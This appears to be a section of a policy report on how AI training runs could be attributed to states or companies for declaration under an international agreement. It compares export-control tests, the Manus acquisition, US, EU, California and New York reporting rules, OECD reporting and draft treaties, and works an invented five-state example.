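### Deemed exports, a test based on staff

American export law also connects technology to countries through individual people. If a company in the United States lets a foreign employee see controlled technology or source code, it has made a "deemed export" to that employee's country, even if nothing crosses a border. Showing someone a design on a screen or explaining it in a conversation can be enough. If the same thing happens in a third country, such as at a laboratory in London, it is a deemed re-export.

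The employee's country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in India who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or refugees there. It also exempts published information and much university research intended for publication. Employers who sponsor certain American work visas must certify whether the job needs an export licence, so the government learns of many cases from the company before the person starts work.

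The test would assign a single training run to far too many states. A team of 30 researchers might come from ten countries, and each country would have a claim to the same run. A state might also gain or lose a claim whenever someone joined or left the team. And an engineer's home government usually has no power to make the employer disclose anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on citizens abroad suits a crime that one chemist can commit, but a single researcher may know only a small part of a training run and have no right to report it.

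BIS has made little use of the staff test for AI. It exempted deemed exports from the main licence requirements on advanced-chip technology, and the export category for model weights that it created in January 2025 never took effect in practice. The remote-access rule removed that category along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Where the research staff work may still be a useful connecting factor because, unlike their citizenship, it identifies a state that can question them.

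### Manus

In the Manus case, a company changed its headquarters and parent within a few months, and its first state refused to give up control over it. Xiao Hong founded the company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. In March 2025 its engineers there released Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and building websites. The American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round soon afterwards. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, took some of its main engineers there and dismissed most of its staff in China.

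Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Under the headquarters and ultimate-parent test, Manus was Chinese at the start of the year, became Singaporean in the summer, and would belong to an American group once the sale closed.

China's Ministry of Commerce announced in January 2026 that it would examine the sale under the laws on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, used the country's security review of foreign investment to prohibit the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. Manus was later restructured.

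The security review is based on measures in force since January 2021. They cover investments affecting national security that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" in China, including purchases of shares or assets in Chinese companies. For important information technology and other key technologies, the review applies when the foreign investor would gain control. If the investment has already taken place, the authorities can order the investor to sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

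It is debatable whether those measures covered this sale. Meta was buying a foreign group that had its headquarters in Singapore and had already closed most of its business in China. The word "indirectly" supports the Chinese position because it is broad, and buying a foreign holding company can give the buyer control of any Chinese subsidiaries the company still has. But if those subsidiaries held little by then, the order amounted to a claim over technology that had left China months before Meta became involved.

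The export laws would have fit that claim better. China restricts the export of some AI technologies, and its Export Control Law covers controlled items that Chinese citizens or companies provide to foreigners, much like the American rule on deemed exports. The offence, if there was one, would then have been the transfer to Singapore in 2025. It is also doubtful whether Manus had any restricted technology. Its product relied heavily on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and its own contribution was mostly the software that directed them.

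China could enforce its decision without settling these questions. The founders were Chinese citizens, some of them apparently within reach of its authorities, and Meta earned more than $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024. Singapore had no comparable leverage over anyone involved, although the headquarters were there.

Manus was not a developer of very large models, so its case is weak evidence of how often such a company would owe a declaration. But it shows that a state may keep a claim based on where engineers first built a technology, whatever happens to the company afterwards. If a developer moved from China to Singapore during a training run, China might regard the run as Chinese and treat a detailed declaration by Singapore as an unlawful export of Chinese technology. An AI agreement would need to specify which country declares a run after such a move and to bar parties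 from using their export laws to stop the declaration.

### Singapore units of Chinese groups

Manus cut its ties with China, but many Chinese groups keep their headquarters there and do foreign business through companies in Singapore. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have substantial operations in the city. Under the chip rules, a subsidiary in Singapore has no advantage over its parent, because BIS goes by the location of the group's headquarters, which is in China.

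The rules are less clear about the sale of finished AI services. If a developer in California sells a Singapore company access to a model that runs in an American data centre, nothing has been exported, so the remote-access rule does not apply. If the model runs in a data centre in Singapore, a very large customer might arguably have "indirect access" to more than 12 million units of processing power, even though it only sends questions to the model. BIS's summary refers to both training and running advanced models, so it does not rule out that reading.

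American developers have mostly had to write their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, but a supplier that checks only the customer's location can sell to a Chinese group's Singapore unit. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by groups headquartered in unsupported countries such as China. Trae, a coding tool from a Singapore unit of ByteDance, stopped offering Claude that November.

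Anthropic's test combines a share of ownership with the owner's headquarters. It differs slightly from the Affiliates Rule, because only one of them covers a company that is exactly half Chinese-owned. A supplier can set whatever threshold it likes, since nobody has a right to buy its services. But two governments with different thresholds would disagree about who had to declare a 50–50 venture's training runs.

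### Denying chips and declaring runs

The chip rules show that private companies can trace corporate parents when their business depends on it. Cloud providers and chip sellers will now have to ask who their customers are, who owns them and how much computing power they use. A registry of training runs would need nearly the same facts. But several features that make a parent test tolerable for denying goods would cause problems if the test were used to decide who must declare training runs.

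An export official only needs to know whether a company has a link to a listed country. Neither Britain nor Japan is listed, so BIS never has to decide which of the two a joint venture between a British and a Japanese group belongs to. An attribution rule has to assign that venture to a state, and all governments must reach the same answer, whereas BIS can apply its own test without their agreement.

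Doubt about ownership also affects export controls and declarations differently. An exporter can decline an order when it cannot trace the customer's owners. But if a government cannot trace a developer's parent, it may decide that the training run is another state's responsibility, and the run may go undeclared. A default duty on the host state, like the one proposed for satellite launches, would correct for this if it applied whenever the parent was still unknown by a fixed date.

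Export controls can also apply these tests without the other government's cooperation. BIS can refuse chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese group without asking China for anything. But if an AI agreement assigned the subsidiary's training run to the state of its parent, China would have to declare the run and would need the legal power to get information from a company abroad. If China had not joined the agreement, the parent test would leave no state responsible for declaring training runs by the groups that the chip rules were written to cover.

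A company that stands to lose its supply of chips has a strong reason to move its headquarters or sell shares until the export controls no longer cover it. A duty to report a training run would be a much smaller burden, so fewer companies would reorganise to escape it, provided that a declaration did not expose their secrets or lead to a ban. That condition might fail if governments also used the declarations to enforce export controls. A Chinese developer that named its parent to a Malaysian data centre for an international register would have to expect that the answer could also reach BIS and end its access to the machines. It would then have a reason to hide its parent from both the register and BIS, so an agreement would have to limit what governments could do with the declarations.

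## AI reporting laws and direct filing by companies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have also written reporting rules for AI developers, each of which has to define which companies must report. A 2024 American proposal relied mainly on where a company was incorporated. The European Union's test depends on where a developer markets its model, while California and New York start with who trained it. The G7 has set up a voluntary scheme under which companies report directly to the OECD.

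### The American proposal of September 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing very capable AI models. In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

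The duty would have fallen on any "covered U.S. person" that carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or that acquired, developed or came to possess a very large computing cluster. The term included:

- American citizens and permanent residents;
- organisations formed under the law of the United States or of any jurisdiction within it, together with their foreign branches;
- any individual located in the United States.

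For companies this is an incorporation test that extends to branches, much like the remedy Gestri proposed for chemical weapons. *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, points out that the proposal does not mention subsidiaries, which suggests that it would not have covered them. An American developer that trained a model in London through a branch would have had to report the run, but if it had used a British subsidiary, probably nobody would have had to report it.

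It was also unclear whether foreign companies operating in the United States had to report. Steptoe reads the definition as covering entities located there, but the text applies the location test only to individuals. On a literal reading, a Canadian company could have trained a model in Texas through a branch without reporting it. Its engineers in Texas were covered persons, but it is doubtful that an employee "conducts" a run that the employer directs and pays for.

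Companies would have sent BIS a quarterly notice that included their plans for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The answers would have had to state who owned and who possessed the model's weights. They could have revealed that a group trained a model in one company and kept the weights in another, but BIS would have questioned only companies that had already reported a training run or a cluster. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

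President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and the proposal never took effect. No federal law has replaced it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an executive order from that month that only set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models. One of several drafts in Congress, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws on the most advanced models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

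### Placing a model on the European market

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. These duties apply regardless of the provider's country or the location of the computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes in a comparison last updated in July 2026 that the strictest duties generally apply to any company that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that is or will be available in the EU.

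A provider outside the EU deals with the European Commission in these steps:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since developers plan large runs in advance, this can happen before training ends.
2. Before it places the model on the market, it gives a written mandate to an authorised representative established in the EU.
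3. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
4. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

The Commission supervises these models for all 27 member states, so an American developer does not have to work out whether France or Ireland is responsible for it. The words "has it developed" also cover a Dutch company that orders a model from an American contractor. If the Dutch company puts its name on the model and offers it in Europe, it is the provider, regardless of who ran the computers.

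A market test does not cover models that never reach the market. METR quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer that trains a model outside Europe does not have to notify the Commission if it uses the model only for its own research there, or if it sells the model everywhere except Europe. If the developer decides to sell it in Europe a year later, the Commission may first learn of the training run long after it ended. An agreement concerned with what a model can do, rather than who buys it, would need a notification duty that begins with training.

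The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Affiliates in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is any person that, directly or through intermediaries, controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

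Affiliates therefore count toward the size of the group, so a wealthy group cannot escape the stricter duties by training its models in a new subsidiary with no revenue. But the Act does not require the affiliates to file anything, and the duty stays with the person who trained the model. In a group like Alphabet, which divides the staff and funding of DeepMind's research among several companies, a regulator could argue that more than one of them trained the model.

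The definition also counts the group's combined revenue but not its combined computing power. Suppose two sister companies each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to the same model. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ puts the model over the limit, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to reach that limit. Each company could argue that it does not qualify. California would probably reply that one of them initiated the whole run and intended to use the total.

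New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies the definitions of an affiliate and a large developer. It adds a definition of "person" that may close the gap, because the definition includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model trained in Norway by a British company would come under the Act once it operated in the state.

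From that date a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the contents:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal place of business and its offices in New York;
- its main owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

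This statement comes closer than anything else in these laws to recording a developer's corporate nationality, but it omits the country of incorporation, the other companies in the group and the location of the computers. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone with an ownership interest of 5% or more. If either is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. A wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company seems to fall under both thresholds. The 50% threshold reveals a parent company but not a group of large minority shareholders, so a developer has much less to disclose once it lists its shares.

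The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. An AI agreement could use the ownership condition to detect transfers within a corporate group. New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

The table compares how the laws find the company that must report.

| Law | Who must report | Link to the territory | Treatment of the group | Status in early December 2026 |
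|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | the covered person conducting the run or holding the cluster | formation under American law; for individuals, citizenship, permanent residence or presence | foreign branches included, subsidiaries not mentioned | never took effect |
| EU AI Act | the provider, including one that has a model developed | placing the model on the EU market | no test based on the parent | in force and enforceable |
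| California SB 53 | the person who trained the model or began to | none in the definitions | affiliates count towards revenue | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | as in California, with a broad definition of "person" | model developed, deployed or operating partly in the state | affiliates count towards revenue | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American research institute AEI, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a developer to announce a training run. California, for example, requires a large developer to publish its safety framework, issue a report when it releases a model, and send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. These laws are therefore more useful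 for defining which companies must report than for deciding what a declaration should contain. They could also be short-lived, because a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Company reports to the OECD

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework based on that code. Developers answer questions about their practices, and no ministry has to approve or forward their reports. The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website under the developer's name.

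Thirteen companies initially promised to take part in the OECD's reporting framework (Digital Policy Alert, *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, 2025). Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). The first responses, from 19 companies, appeared in April 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Reporting Framework*). They included one from the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. The first round eventually produced 25 reports for the OECD to analyse (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

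Not all of the reports came from developers of large models. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a chamber of commerce's copy of an OECD announcement, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce and Fujitsu, and also mentions advisory, research and educational institutions. The OECD launched a revised form on 2 June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next review (OECD (2026)).

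The names of the filers do not always show which companies a report covers. Rakuten Group, Inc. is a parent company. SoftBank Corp. is a Japanese telecommunications subsidiary of SoftBank Group, so its name does not show whether the report also covers the parent's other businesses. "Google" could mean the American company of that name, all of Alphabet's AI work, or something in between, with or without DeepMind's London company. This ambiguity matters little in a report on safety practices, which may be the same throughout the group. In a register of training runs, it could mean that a subsidiary's run is not identified separately in its parent's report, or that the run is reported twice.

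The form does little to resolve the question. Its original version had seven sections, on subjects such as risk identification, transparency and the labelling of AI-generated content. The governance questions covered how an organisation manages AI risk, and no section dealt with its owners or subsidiaries. Readers can search the published reports by country, so each report is linked to at least one country.

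Companies that file directly still face questions about their nationality. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* limits participation to organisations "based in" jurisdictions that meet certain conditions. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's policy site, describes these jurisdictions as OECD and related countries. "Based in" is no more exact than "headquartered". If Singapore qualifies and China does not, a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could claim eligibility, and the OECD would have to decide whether the subsidiary was based in Singapore or merely had an office there.

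Companies have shown that they can report to an international organisation without going through their governments. But they volunteered, chose their own reporting entity, and did not have to disclose any training runs. The scheme does not show what a company would do if its lawyers advised against filing.

### One return for a run in several countries

Direct filing is attractive for training runs mainly because a company can describe the whole run in one filing. Suppose a group trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using linked clusters in three countries: 6 × 10²⁵ in Texas, 5 × 10²⁵ in Norway and 4 × 10²⁵ in Malaysia. If each state had to declare only the computation on its territory, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, none of them would declare anything. A single return from the group would give the total and each site's share.

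Nobody would have to decide beforehand whether the run was American, Norwegian or Malaysian. If the group moved its headquarters halfway through, as Manus did, it would correct one line of the return, and the same party would still have the duty to file. The registry could send a copy to every state named in the return, so that Norway could check the Norwegian figure against the one the data centre had given it.

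Companies would object to filing the same facts with the registry, the European Commission and two or three American states. California's law already provides a way to avoid such duplication for incident reports. The state may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then satisfy California's rule by complying with the federal one. New York has copied this, but requires developers to send it the federal report at the same time. An AI agreement could likewise provide that a return to the registry satisfies any national duty to report the same facts. Taking part in the Hiroshima framework has no such effect, and the OECD expressly warns that it is not equivalent to complying with other frameworks.

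The European system is a better precedent for compulsory filing than the Hiroshima reports because it requires American developers to notify a body other than their own government. But the Commission can fine them and restrict their access to a large market, and an international registry would probably have neither power.

### Which company signs the return

Direct filing removes the need to choose between states but leaves open which company in the group should file. One company may design a model while others employ the researchers, rent the chips or own the weights. If the agreement only requires "the developer" to file, each company can plausibly claim that another is the developer.

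The best remedy is for the group to appoint one filing company before the run starts, and for every participating group company to remain liable until the appointed company has filed. An employee in London would not need to know what the registry had received from California, but the London company's directors would have good reason to ask for the receipt. If the group appointed no company, the duty could fall to the ultimate parent or, where no state party had jurisdiction over the parent, to the group company that ordered the run. Tax law uses a similar order of fallbacks.

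An agreement would also have to define the group. California and New York do not define "control", which leaves room for the arguments that troubled Lord Parker in 1916. Large groups already prepare consolidated accounts. Accounting standards determine which companies' results the parent must include, and an auditor checks the list. Country-by-country tax reports start from the same accounts. A filing rule could adopt the list of companies in those accounts and add any left out because they are small or up for sale.

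The filer also has to be identifiable before training begins. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether a person can tell before training begins that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. A rule based on consolidated accounts meets both criteria fairly well for a listed group, but less well for a private company that publishes no accounts. Such a company would have to give the registry a list of its subsidiaries.

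### Joint ventures and rented computing

If two groups each own half of a company and neither consolidates it, the company is on neither group's list, but it can sign its own return. The case is harder when the partners have only a contract, under which one supplies data, another chips and a third engineers.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the consortium's coordinator, although in some cases it may be the consortium itself. An AI agreement could strengthen this rule by requiring the partners to name a coordinator before training starts. If they did not, each would have to file the complete return, and one partner's filing would discharge the others. A partner that lacked some of the facts would then have to obtain them by contract before handing over its chips or data. New York's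 definition of a "person" would let a regulator treat such a group as one developer, but it contains no rule for choosing which member must file.

For rented computing, the best remedy is for both the developer and the cloud company to report. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed duties on both, according to CSIS. The laws that California and New York later enacted apply only to developers, so if a developer fails to report, the state has no second report that would reveal the omission.

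The American proposal of 2024 would have produced two reports in some cases, because possession of a cluster triggered a report separately from a training run. But the cluster had to be capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That means roughly 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the limit would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds

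A cluster half that size would finish the same run in 58 days, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. If a developer carried out a reportable run there, BIS would have had to rely on the developer's report alone.

The hardware limit would have to be lower to produce two reports for every large run. A limit that covered every cluster able to complete 10²⁶ operations within a year, again at 40% of maximum speed, would be about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 8,000 H100s. The cloud company would report the cluster, its location and the customer's registration number, and the developer would report the run under the same number. The lower limit would cost more, because it would cover many clusters that never carry out a run large enough to report. A developer could still spread its work over several smaller clusters, so cloud companies would need to ask customers whether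 a job was part of a larger run.

When a customer reserves an entire cluster for years, it is unclear who has "possession" of it, and the tax rule on servers raises the same doubt. The investors who own the chips might also possess it. An agreement could avoid this question by requiring whoever operates the machines day to day to file the hardware report. That company can usually be found at the site, and the host state has power over it.

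### Which state compels a company that does not file

A company's nationality matters again when it ignores its duty to file, because in practice only a state can compel it. Companies that file willingly cause little trouble under any rule, so an agreement will be judged by what happens to the few that refuse. Those companies will not volunteer which state can discipline them.

Direct filing makes this stage easier in one respect, because a company sends only one return however many states order it to file, so the orders do not lead to double declarations. An agreement could therefore let every state party in which the group has a company, a cluster or a significant market compel a return. The agreement would need a rule against punishing the company twice, such as one that reduces a later fine by the amount of an earlier one.

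When several states share a power, each may wait for another to act, so one state should have a duty to act. When a developer registers, it could name a state party that has agreed in writing to enforce the rules against it, and the registry could refuse a number to any developer without such a state. For an unregistered developer, the duty could fall on the state party that hosts the largest share of the run's computing power. In the example above, that would be the United States, which hosts 40%. If the United States were not a party, the duty would pass to Norway, which hosts a third.

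This is still an attribution rule. It differs from the rules for state declarations because officials would use it only after a company fails to file, and because an error does less harm. Norway's order to the company is valid even if Norway turns out not to be the largest host. The rule also depends on somebody discovering the run, which is another reason to have separate reports from cluster operators.

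States without a large developer have less influence than these rules might suggest. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied jurisdictions that must govern models built elsewhere by companies they "cannot license or tax". Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. They place developers by headquarters, so Britain's status as home to a frontier developer could depend on whether DeepMind counts as a developer itself or as part of an American one.

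A large market such as the EU has some power to license foreign developers, because it can make compliance a condition of selling there. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that this influence stops at the border, because a company can sell the same model to everyone while giving full documentation to European customers and very little to others. This argument is weaker for training runs, because each run takes place only once. If one large market requires the developer to report a run to an international registry, every member of the registry benefits. Sales conditions would not work for a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

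The penalty has to be large enough that a developer would rather file than pay it. New York can charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, or $365,000 a year, and up to $1 million for a first failure to send other required documents. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run might prefer to pay. The European fine of up to 3% of turnover is harder to ignore, and a refusal by cloud companies to start the developer's next run might be more effective than either.

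No remedy applies to a company whose staff, computers and customers are all in states outside the agreement. Nobody could require such a company to report, but direct filing has an advantage over declarations by states because the company can report voluntarily without waiting for its government to join.

### When secrecy or export law forbids the filing

A company that is willing to file may be unable to do so lawfully. British ministers could use the Act of 1980 to stop it, and the American or Chinese government could use its export laws. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the American government issued an export control directive that barred people who were not American citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The directive covered access to the models, not reports about them. But a similar order could stop a developer from giving an international registry a detailed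 account of how it trained a restricted model, because most of the registry's staff would be foreigners to any one government.

A state that makes the declaration can decide what to reveal, but a company that files directly may have to break either the agreement's rules or its own country's law. Existing AI laws offer little protection against this conflict. California and New York both let developers redact published documents to comply with federal or state law, but neither state's provision mentions foreign law. A British developer under a ministerial order would have to rely on another ground for redaction, such as trade secrets.

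States parties could remove most of the conflict by agreeing on a short list of facts that every party must allow companies to file. The list might include the name of the filing company, the dates of the training run, the FLOP used, the locations of the computers and the companies that operate them. These facts reveal little about how to build a model, although they can show how much a developer is spending. Governments would still object to filing them for military projects, so the agreement would need a separate procedure for those.

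For anything beyond the list, an AI agreement could reasonably copy California's rule on redactions, which requires the developer to describe what it has left out and why, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. The agreement could also require a state that forbids a company to file a required fact to supply that fact itself, or to arrange for inspectors to see it on its own territory. This duty would fall on whichever state issued the order, so nobody would need to determine the company's nationality. If two states issued conflicting orders, each would be responsible for the facts it had withheld.

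A state outside the agreement would have no such duty, and it might forbid its developers to tell the registry anything. Operators of clusters in member states could still report the hardware, the dates and the name on the contract. A member state could also require developers to get their government's permission to file before they rent a large cluster, and a developer without that permission would have to train elsewhere.

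## Draft AI agreements tested on one training run

Researchers have drafted several agreements under which states or companies would declare training runs or the computers that carry them out. Most of the drafts are precise about chips and FLOP but vague about which state is responsible for a company that works in several countries.

### Whom the drafts oblige to declare

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would report any run above 10²² FLOP to a new technical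 body before it started, giving it the code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Article IV applies this reporting duty to runs by the member itself or by "any entity within its jurisdiction".

Article II defines 20 terms, but "entity" and "jurisdiction" are not among them, and Article IV does not mention subsidiaries, branches or parent companies. Other articles seem to use "jurisdiction" in different senses. Article I obliges parties to prevent superintelligence within their "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders. Article V refers to clusters of chips "within their jurisdiction", where the word most naturally means territory. A state that claims authority over its companies' foreign subsidiaries could therefore read Article IV as covering them, while a state that rejects such claims could read it as excluding them. Article IV of the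 Biological Weapons Convention is ambiguous in the same way.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses the same phrase, also without defining it, and acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law. The two versions differ in who sees a declaration. In the earlier one, the new agency keeps declarations to itself unless it finds a violation, so only its staff could notice that two states had declared the same run. In the later one, the technical body passes the information to the United States and China, which could compare it with their own intelligence.

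In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal restatement, the duty covers runs "in a signatory's jurisdiction". This wording ties jurisdiction to the run instead of the company, which favours the state where the computers are. But a summary is weak evidence that the drafters meant to change the rule. The *Summary* also describes a preliminary stage in which the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs. The two governments would have to decide whether this included an American company's run in Norway.

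The drafts' hardware rules are easier to apply. Under Article V of Scher and colleagues' text, each party sends the technical body a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and updates it at least every 90 days. The register gives the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed that states report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. But Miotti's treaty makes each state responsible for developers active "under said State Party's jurisdiction", which raises the same question as MIRI's phrase.

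Even a single cluster can span more than one country. Scher and colleagues count chips at separate sites as one cluster if a network lets them work together, while Baker and colleagues do so if a single entity controls them. Baker and colleagues would require both the owners and the users of large clusters to make declarations. If a developer links rented computers in two countries, each cloud company controls its own machines and the developer controls the work. It is unclear whether any single entity controls the whole cluster in Baker and colleagues' sense, but a duty on users would still cover the developer.

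*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying states instead of declaring training runs. An international organisation would certify that a state met common standards, and the state's own regulator would oversee the firms there. Certified states could refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. An assessor who compared two states' laws might find a gap like the one between Irish and American tax residence before a company used it. But the import ban would need its own attribution rule, because customs officials would have to decide where a model came from if its researchers, computers and managers were in different states.

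Two proposals adopt the design of MIRI's draft and turn to other questions. In *The Closing Window* (2026), each state carries out the measures at home, subject to international verification, so its own law would presumably determine which companies are covered. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when the parties should relax their limits. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have joined, but that some states less able to develop advanced AI have not. A multinational group could easily have its managers or computers in one of those states.

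### An invented run in five states

The following case is invented. A corporate group trains one model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, and its activities connect the run to five states:

- R is the state of the subsidiary that employs the researchers, rents the computers and conducts the run. The group formed this company under R's law.
- C is where a local cloud company's machines perform 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
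- D is where another local cloud company's machines perform the other 0.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- P is where the group incorporated its ultimate parent.
- M is where the parent's board and senior managers work.

All five states have joined an agreement that allows large training runs and only requires states to declare those above 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's draft would prohibit the run because it uses 160 times the draft's compute limit.

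If each state counts only the computing on its own territory, nobody declares the run. C finds 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and D finds 0.7 × 10²⁶, both below the threshold, although the whole run is 60% above it. The group may have split the run in good faith, because neither country had enough electricity for all of it.

A rule based on the subsidiary's incorporation, the oldest test of a company's nationality, requires R to declare all 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. R can question the subsidiary's directors and staff, and the rental contracts show how much computing took place in C and D. But the group chose to form the subsidiary in R and could have picked a more lenient state. If it had used a branch of the parent instead, P would have had to declare the run.

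The headquarters test that American export officials apply to chip buyers would make M the declaring state if "headquarters" means the place where managers run the parent. If the agreement leaves the word undefined, M and P could each expect the other to declare. Even if they agree on M, the subsidiary in R holds most of the facts. M can order the parent's managers to obtain them, and R is less likely to object to that than to M ordering the subsidiary directly.

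If every state with any link must declare, the registry receives five declarations of the same run:

5 × 1.6 × 10²⁶ = 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The declarations might name different companies, because C would know the subsidiary as a customer and P might know only the parent.

Under joint sponsorship, the rule for seabed mining, a company's state of nationality and the state whose nationals effectively control it both sponsor the company. R would sponsor the subsidiary as its state of nationality. Because the parent controls the subsidiary, the second sponsor would be P if the parent's nationality depends on incorporation, or M if it depends on the real seat. On the regulatory reading of control, R would be the only sponsor. Two sponsors that sign one declaration would report 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but separate declarations would count the run twice, for a total of 3.2 × 10²⁶.

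The order used for country-by-country tax reports begins with the state where the parent is resident. If only M treats the parent as resident, the parent reports to M, M declares the run, and the other four states have nothing to file.

With direct filing, the group appoints the subsidiary, which sends the registry one return showing the total and the amounts computed in C and D. No state makes a declaration. If the return does not arrive and the developer has not registered with any state, C must compel the filing because it hosted the largest share of the computing, 56%.

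The table gives these results and those for the same run if M has not joined. Totals are simple sums of the declarations, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP. The results for joint sponsorship assume the economic reading of control, a parent whose nationality depends on incorporation, and a single joint declaration.

| Rule | Who declares if all five have joined | Total | Who declares if M has not joined | Total |
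|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory, with each state's computing counted separately | nobody | 0 | nobody | 0 |
| Incorporation of the subsidiary | R | 1.6 | R | 1.6 |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | M | 1.6 | nobody | 0 |
| Every state with any link | R, C, D, P and M | 8.0 | R, C, D and P | 6.4 |
| Joint sponsorship | R and P | 1.6 | R and P | 1.6 |
| Fallback order from tax | M | 1.6 | R | 1.6 |
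| Direct filing | the subsidiary | 1.6 | the subsidiary, if it can get the facts | 1.6 |

### The same run with M outside the agreement

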